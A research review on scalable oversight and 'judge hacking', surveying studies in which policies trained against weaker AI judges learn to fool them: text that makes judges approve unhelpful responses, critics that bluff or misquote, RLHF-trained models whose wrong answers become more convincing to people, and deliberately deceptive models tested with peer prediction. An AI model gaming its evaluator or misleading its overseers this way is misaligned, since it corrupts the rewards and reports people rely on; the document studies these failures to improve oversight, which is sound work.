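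This can happen even when the judge is no weaker than the policy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model learned from its own verdicts on its answers to grade-school maths problems. Its approval of its answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The original model, used as a fixed judge, accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% after one round. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's approval didn't become inflated. Wang also saw approval rise without a detectable gain in accuracy, mostly with judges larger than the policy.

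### How much the critic helped

The critic raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points, or 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. That percentage is rough because it comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and only one with true answers. The researchers also warn that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates the certainty of the critic's advantage.

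More importantly, the judge stayed accurate for longer and the policy kept most of its gains. However, the runs with a critic used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. Some of the delay in judge hacking may therefore come from slower training.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge even sooner. A critic helped, and letting the policy reply to the critic helped more. Training against the weakened judge with a critic and a reply produced a policy almost as accurate as training against the normal judge with a critic alone. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, which the critic had already kept accurate.

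The quality of the arguments was less encouraging. With the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed or misquoted the solution, and the policy replied with emphatic language. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept bad arguments unless these lead the policy to learn the wrong thing, because they discard the critic after training and keep only the policy's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts.

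Several other changes didn't help:

- **Comparing two solutions.** The researchers hoped that a judge would be harder to fool if it could see a correct solution next to a wrong one. In a preliminary test, the policy hacked this judge faster, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. Pairwise judging can be better for ranking models and still be worse for training.
- **Numbered steps.** Making the policy write short, numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and it then got worse faster.
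- **A critic that doesn't learn.** Ready-made critics did no better than having no critic, which suggests that the critic has to adapt as the policy does.

The judge may also limit how much a critic can achieve. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a critic with the answer key. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for its own verdicts, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to give the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too reluctant to change its mind.

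### When the critic fools the judge

The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer, it won almost every debate, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think that debate training leads to a hacked judge unless something restricts the debaters. But a word limit may also stop the critic from explaining subtle errors, which are the ones a weaker judge most needs help with.

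Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton discuss. The critic learned to mislead the judge with baseless criticism. This judge hacking got worse during training, but the policy's accuracy still rose.

These results are compatible, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to mislead it, the judge accepts 40% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The difference has halved, from 60 points to 30, but right solutions still earn more reward on average, so the policy can keep learning. The judge would be useless for measuring the policy's accuracy, though, because it now rejects most right solutions.

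The two experiments also used different tasks. Wells and colleagues' policy had nearly mastered its maths problems before training, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Some of the gain may have come from learning to work within that limit. The policy in the DeepMind study still had room to improve at the task itself, so that study better represents future training.

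Even so, the DeepMind study covers only a small capability gap. At its peak with a critic, the policy solved about eight percentage points more of the problems than the judge. The two models also belong to the same family, and a much stronger policy, or an unrelated one, might fail in different ways. All the tasks had a single correct answer, and the researchers expect the judge to have more trouble telling a sound argument from a persuasive one on more subjective tasks.

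### High marks from a stronger judge

For tasks without an answer key, researchers can check a policy with a judge stronger than the one that trained it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this check can fail.

One study treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller judges (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) to reproduce them. Some of the small judges reasoned before giving a score and others gave it immediately. The judges then rewarded policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for their responses to ordinary user requests. Many of the judges were as large as the policies or larger, so the study mainly tests whether a small judge can replace a large one.

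Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it. Most reached the top score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Training with the reasoning judges raised scores but did not always produce helpful responses. Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions earned higher and higher scores from gpt-oss-120b too, with a sharp rise after 700 to 1,000 training steps. But one of these policies had stopped doing what users asked. In the 100 examples the researchers checked, it consistently wrote text that led the judge to approve unhelpful responses. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to target this text, but it still approved the responses.

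The trick also worked on a different judge. GPT-4.1, judging the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, scored this 8-billion-parameter policy at 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, just below o3's 86.8%. A reader who saw only the leaderboard would have thought a small model had caught up with some of the best models of 2025.

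A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test didn't predict any of this:

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did its policies earn high scores from gpt-oss-120b? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on the scores | 86.0 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

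The two judges with the highest agreement had nearly equal scores, but training against them produced very different policies. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the large judge's reasoning was essential for getting high scores from it. One possible explanation is that the small judge also picked up the large judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool the small one could fool both.

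This is a problem for Brown-Cohen and Kenton's plan to use a more powerful judge in place of ground truth on open-ended tasks. A rise in the powerful judge's scores may mean that the policy has improved or that both judges share a weakness. In this case, people could tell which had happened by reading a few responses, because the policy was plainly refusing harmless requests.

### Answers that convince people

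People can't always see the problem by reading the answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training of this kind makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of.)

One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Training used automatic rewards that imitated human judgment. People then had three minutes to evaluate each answer and could read the passage, or ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run it. The last two columns cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

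| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward based on evaluations of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward based on two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. Their wrong arguments became more consistent and seemed better supported, and their faulty programs more often passed the few tests people wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original, so they weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models did become more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement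 learning in general.

The policies learned to satisfy an automatic substitute for the evaluators, who never rewarded them directly, but what they learned also convinced people. Training against a weaker AI judge that overlooks the same things as people could have the same effect, and a developer who spot-checked the answers might then think the model had improved. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the figures don't show how often experts would miss a current model's errors.

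### Knowing when to stop training

A policy trained against a weaker judge may improve before it gets worse, so the obvious remedy is to stop at the peak. With an answer key, a developer can find the peak by measuring accuracy throughout training. The judge's approval doesn't reveal it, because approval can rise in the same way whether the policy is improving or getting worse. In this invented example, the judge always accepts 90% of right answers:

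| Stage | True accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 65% | 30% | 69% |
| Later, if the policy has improved | 80% | 30% | 78% |
| Later, if the policy has learned to fool the judge | 60% | 60% | 78% |

Experts could label a sample of answers at regular intervals. With 1,000 labels and a true accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about 2.7 points, more than the gain from the critic in the DeepMind study. Such a sample would reveal a collapse in accuracy but could miss the start of a slow decline. In open-ended work, the policy's answers also change during training, so each check would need new labels.

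A developer could also replace some of the judge's rewards with true ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports that true rewards on every tenth training step let the policy recover from milder hacking, although it learned more slowly. Preventing a complete collapse took true rewards on every second step, and a developer who can supply that many has little need for the judge. Even with that many, the policy kept producing the text that fooled the checker.

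Automatic detectors of judge hacking may help. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used one to decide when to stop training, and the resulting models did better than those trained without it. But GPT-4 judged both what counted as hacking and which model was better, so the test would have missed any trick that fooled GPT-4. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognizing faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

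Even a perfect detector of hacking wouldn't be enough to decide when to stop training. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, hacking was measurable before the policy's accuracy on training problems peaked, so stopping at the first sign of hacking could mean stopping too early.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore care more about how long accuracy stays near its peak than about the extra two points. If it stays there for many training steps, the developer doesn't need to know exactly when to stop. So far they have shown this only for maths, where the developer could have used an answer key to find the peak anyway.

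## Whether the gap or the judge's own skill decides

A judge may fail because the policy is too far ahead of it, or because the judge is bad at the task no matter who wrote the answers. On the gap account, accuracy depends on how far the policy's ability exceeds the judge's, so a fixed judge gets worse with each stronger policy. On the judge account, accuracy depends on the judge's own skill, so a good enough judge stays accurate however strong the policy becomes. A developer who accepts the gap account has to replace the judge whenever a stronger policy appears, while one who accepts the judge account can look for a good judge and keep it.

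The invented figures below show what each account might predict, with ability on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Judge's ability | Policy's ability | Capability gap | Accuracy, gap account | Accuracy, judge account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 10 | 75% | 65% |
| 50 | 80 | 30 | 60% | 65% |
| 70 | 80 | 10 | 75% | 80% |

Many experiments compare a weak judge with a strong one on the same policy, as in the bottom two rows. The stronger judge also has a smaller gap to the policy, so both accounts predict the same 15-point improvement. For example, the policy in the August 2026 debate-training study hacked a weakened judge sooner, which fits either account. To separate the two accounts, researchers have to change the policy and keep the judge (the top two rows), or compare judges of different ability at the same gap (the top and bottom rows).

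### The same judge with stronger policies

*Variation in Verification* had its models judge each other's answers, so it shows how the same judge does with different models. Nearly every judge caught a smaller share of the errors when the model it was judging was stronger, which the judge's own skill alone can't explain.

On fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o discarded the answers it judged wrong, the gap fell to 2.5 points, mainly because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors.

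The gap in ability alone doesn't explain the results either. If it did, a better judge would make up for a better policy. But with strong policies, GPT-4o had little advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge, and filtering with either raised accuracy by no more than about ten points. The errors of strong policies seem to be hard for all these judges to detect. Li's coding experiment also suggests this, because its judges accepted more failed fixes from the more capable agents, even though one judge was newer than several of the models it judged.

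The gap may matter less when judges only have to tell which model is stronger. Judges had that task in the study that followed models over successive half-years, and their predictions of the models' ability didn't get worse as the gap widened.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also paired every judge with every policy. Five policies planned sequences of calls to software tools, and six judges scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria. A program produced the correct scores by comparing each plan with a known solution. The table shows how closely the judges agreed with the program on the hardest version of the tasks, when the judges couldn't see the solution.

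| Policy | Agreement, lowest to highest judge | Change in average agreement with a default of half marks |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 69.0–73.3% | +5.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9–79.0% | +4.1 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.1–81.7% | +1.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3–84.6% | +0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4–81.2% | +0.5 points |

The choice of judge made little difference. On GPT-5.4's plans, gpt-oss-20B reached 79.5% agreement, and GPT-5.4, judging its own plans, reached 79.8%. Among the other four policies, agreement rose with the policy's strength, the opposite of what the gap account predicts.

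But the instructions made full marks the default, which raises agreement on better plans whether or not the judge can find mistakes. When the researchers made half marks the default, agreement rose most for the weakest policies. Verma and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the tasks sets a limit that a more capable judge can't raise. They may be right, but the judges also gave identical marks 92.6% of the time when they didn't have the solution, which the researchers attribute to the prompt. Pairing every judge with every policy isn't enough if a judge can score well by approving plans.

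### Separate ratings for judges and debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat supervision as a game between a judge and the model it supervises. In their debate experiments, the judge won if it picked the right side after three rounds. Each model received one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, fitted to the results of all the pairings:

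chance that the judge is right = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)),

where J is the judge's rating and D is the debaters' rating. With equal ratings the judge is right half the time, and with a lead of 100 points it is right 64% of the time.

The researchers then plotted these ratings against general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena. They expected a curve that is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again. Below some level of ability a model can't do the task at all, and above another level more ability doesn't help. Where the data covered only part of this curve, they fitted a simpler one.

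In debates about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with its general ability, but the debaters' rating stayed level. Two other datasets gave similar results, and on a fourth both ratings were mostly flat. This supports the view that the judge's own skill decides, since more capable debaters didn't make the judge's task harder. Engels and colleagues expected this because debate is adversarial. A stronger model argues better for the wrong answer, but its opponent presumably also argues better for the right one. A judge working alone hears no opponent, so the result may not apply to ordinary judging. The experiment also used only 20 questions from each dataset.

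"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 Arena points, where voters would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven. A judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time. But the tested models spanned only 274 points, so the estimate extends the fitted lines beyond the data. The estimate also allows for a chain of models, each checking a somewhat stronger one, in which every step has to succeed. It uses the number of steps that gives the highest success rate.

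If the debaters' rating is flat, then under the formula, a judge has the same chance against any debater. The low success rate must then come from the judge being weak, not from its distance from the debaters, and the figure would not support the gap account, even though it appears to.

### Much larger models that try to deceive

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested judges on models up to 200 times their size. They told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then checked whether a judge's scores revealed which copies were honest. The judges had 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and the models they judged had 2, 8 or 27 billion.

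Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. This may be due to the gap or to the judges' own lack of skill, because judges with a large size ratio were usually also very small models. In another test, judges of different sizes scored the same group of policies, and the correlation between their scores and correctness was 0.04 for the smallest judge and 0.24 for the largest. Either a smaller gap or greater skill could explain this improvement.

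The researchers proposed a different use for a small model, called peer prediction:

1. Several models answer the same question.
2. The small model estimates how likely it is that model B would give the answer it gave.
3. It reads model A's answer and makes the estimate again.
4. A's score is log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer), so A scores well if its answer made B's easier to predict.

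If A's answer raises the probability of B's answer from 1% to 4%, A scores log 4, or about 1.4. Honest, informative answers should help predict other answers better than misleading ones do, so the small model never has to judge which answer is right.

Peer prediction separated honest from deceptive answers even when one model was more than 100 times the size of the other, and it tended to work better as the ratio grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a small model can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it has just read, and a misleading answer harms its prediction more. They also made an 8-billion-parameter model deceptive, then trained it on peer prediction scores from a 135-million-parameter model. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters.

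A large gap therefore doesn't have to make supervision fail, because the effect depends on what the weaker model has to do. But a larger gap doesn't consistently help. When Qwen2.5-7B gave both the honest and the deceptive answers, the honest one scored higher on 78.5% of questions with a 360-million-parameter model making the predictions, 44.3% with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 74.1% with Qwen2.5-7B itself.

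The method also relies on the other answers being informative. In one test where a 7-billion-parameter model made the predictions, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. A mistake shared by all participants could also score well, since each wrong answer would help predict the others.

### How easily training fools different judges

Wang tried to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own skill by training two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the verdicts of judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 pairings. Wang measured the depth of each judge's failure as the fraction by which its rejection rate for wrong answers fell as the policy trained. For example, a judge that rejects 80% of wrong answers before training and 40% late in training has a depth of 0.5.

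Wang compared this depth with the judge's discrimination, or how often, before training, it marked a right answer higher than a wrong one. Judges that discriminated better tended to fail less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

The other quantity Wang tested was

logit(judge's discrimination) − logit(policy's solve rate),

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). Wang calls this the capability gap, but it grows as the judge gets further ahead of the policy, so it is really the judge's lead. The gap account predicts that a larger lead makes a judge harder to fool. The correlation between lead and depth was −0.30, and its interval, from −0.80 to 0.34, includes zero.

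Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance also contradict the gap account, because in each one the judge with the larger lead reached a depth of 0.5 sooner. In the first, a 3-billion-parameter judge with a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy reached that depth after about 26 training steps, while a 7-billion-parameter judge with a lead of 1.49 over the larger policy took about 90. In the second, a judge with a lead of 1.76 took 19 steps, and one with a lead of 0.99 took 37. In both comparisons, the judge that lasted longer had better discrimination.

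Four judges worked with both policies, which gives a more direct test:

| Judge | Discrimination, 0.5B policy | Discrimination, 1.5B policy | Depth, 0.5B policy | Depth, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.677 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.873 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.697 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Only the 7-billion-parameter judge was fooled more by the stronger policy than by the weaker one, and that difference disappears once Wang corrects for right answers that the marking program misread. An earlier study by Gao and colleagues, which Wang cites, also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters exploited its reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

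The discrimination columns give the gap account more support. Before training, every judge was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from the stronger policy. Discrimination therefore depends on the policy as well as the judge, and a correlation with it may include some of the policy's effect. Wang accepts that 12 pairings can't formally separate the two accounts. The lead is the same discrimination figure minus a constant for each policy, and there were only two policies.

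The study also barely tests judges weaker than the policy. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The remaining judge was the small one that solved nearly as many problems as the policy. Its failure depth was 0.98, compared with 0.97 for a larger judge with similar discrimination, but both depths are so close to the maximum of 1 that they left almost no room for the gap to make a measurable difference.

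A judge's size was a poor predictor of whether it would last. Judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

### When the judge hasn't seen the evidence

A judge can also fail because it lacks information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't give enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

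More skill can't fully solve this problem. The same cautious answer is right if the passages don't mention the cost and wrong if they do. A judge that sees only the answer has to give the same verdict in both cases, unless it knows from elsewhere what the passages contain.

The paper tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims, with and without the documents that people had used to check them. Balanced agreement was 56.5% to 58.7% without the documents and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the worst judge with the documents scored almost 19 points higher than the best judge without them. The paper warns that three judges with similar scores don't prove a limit for every judge.

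Whether a judge needs to see the source depends on the kind of error. Seeing it raised the share of errors found by 21 points on average when the evidence of the error lay entirely outside the answer, but lowered that share by 10 points when the evidence lay entirely in the answer. Judges also need some skill to use a source. For summaries of long documents, the source raised balanced agreement only from 68.9% to 70.0%, apparently because the judge couldn't use so much text.

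Missing information is easy to mistake for a capability gap. An agent that has searched a company's files has information its judge lacks, even if both are the same model. A more capable agent may also find more of this information, so the judge's accuracy would fall as agents improve, even if their reasoning mistakes were no harder to spot. This may explain some of the judge's failures in the debates run by Engels and colleagues, where the judge couldn't read the articles that some questions were about.

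### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better experiment would pair at least five judges with at least five policies, including many judges that are much weaker than the policies they judge. It would measure each judge's skill separately from the main test, by its solve rate and by its discrimination on a common set of answers from other models. With solve rates as the measure of ability for both judges and policies, the researchers could fit

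accuracy = c + b × (judge's ability) − a × (policy's ability).

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| b is positive and a is 0 | Only the judge's own skill matters |
| a and b are positive and equal | Only the gap matters |
| a is positive and b is 0 | Stronger policies' errors are harder for all judges alike |
| a and b are positive but unequal | Both models matter, but a better judge doesn't exactly offset a better policy |

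A straight line may not fit everywhere, so the researchers should also check whether b shrinks as policies improve. The results of *Variation in Verification* suggest that it does.

All the policies would answer the same questions, and only questions that each policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Otherwise the strongest policies' errors would come only from the hardest questions. Each judge would see equal numbers of right and wrong answers from every policy and would have no default verdict, so it would gain nothing by approving everything.

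Judges should come from several families, with stronger and weaker models in each. Limiting how long a judge may reason would also vary its skill within the same family. To test for missing information, each judge would grade the answers twice, once with only the question and answer and once with everything the policy had used. If the extra information removed most of the decline in grading quality as policies got stronger, the judges had lacked evidence rather than ability.

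About 650 answers per pairing would be enough to compare two accuracies near 70% with a margin of error of five points. The number of models matters more, because *a* has to be estimated from differences between policies, and Wang had only two policies.

The same pairings should then go through training, with several policies that start out stronger than their judge, several runs per pairing, and known correct answers to measure the damage against. Wang's whole study took about 67 hours of computing on A100 chips, so a larger version with small models is feasible.
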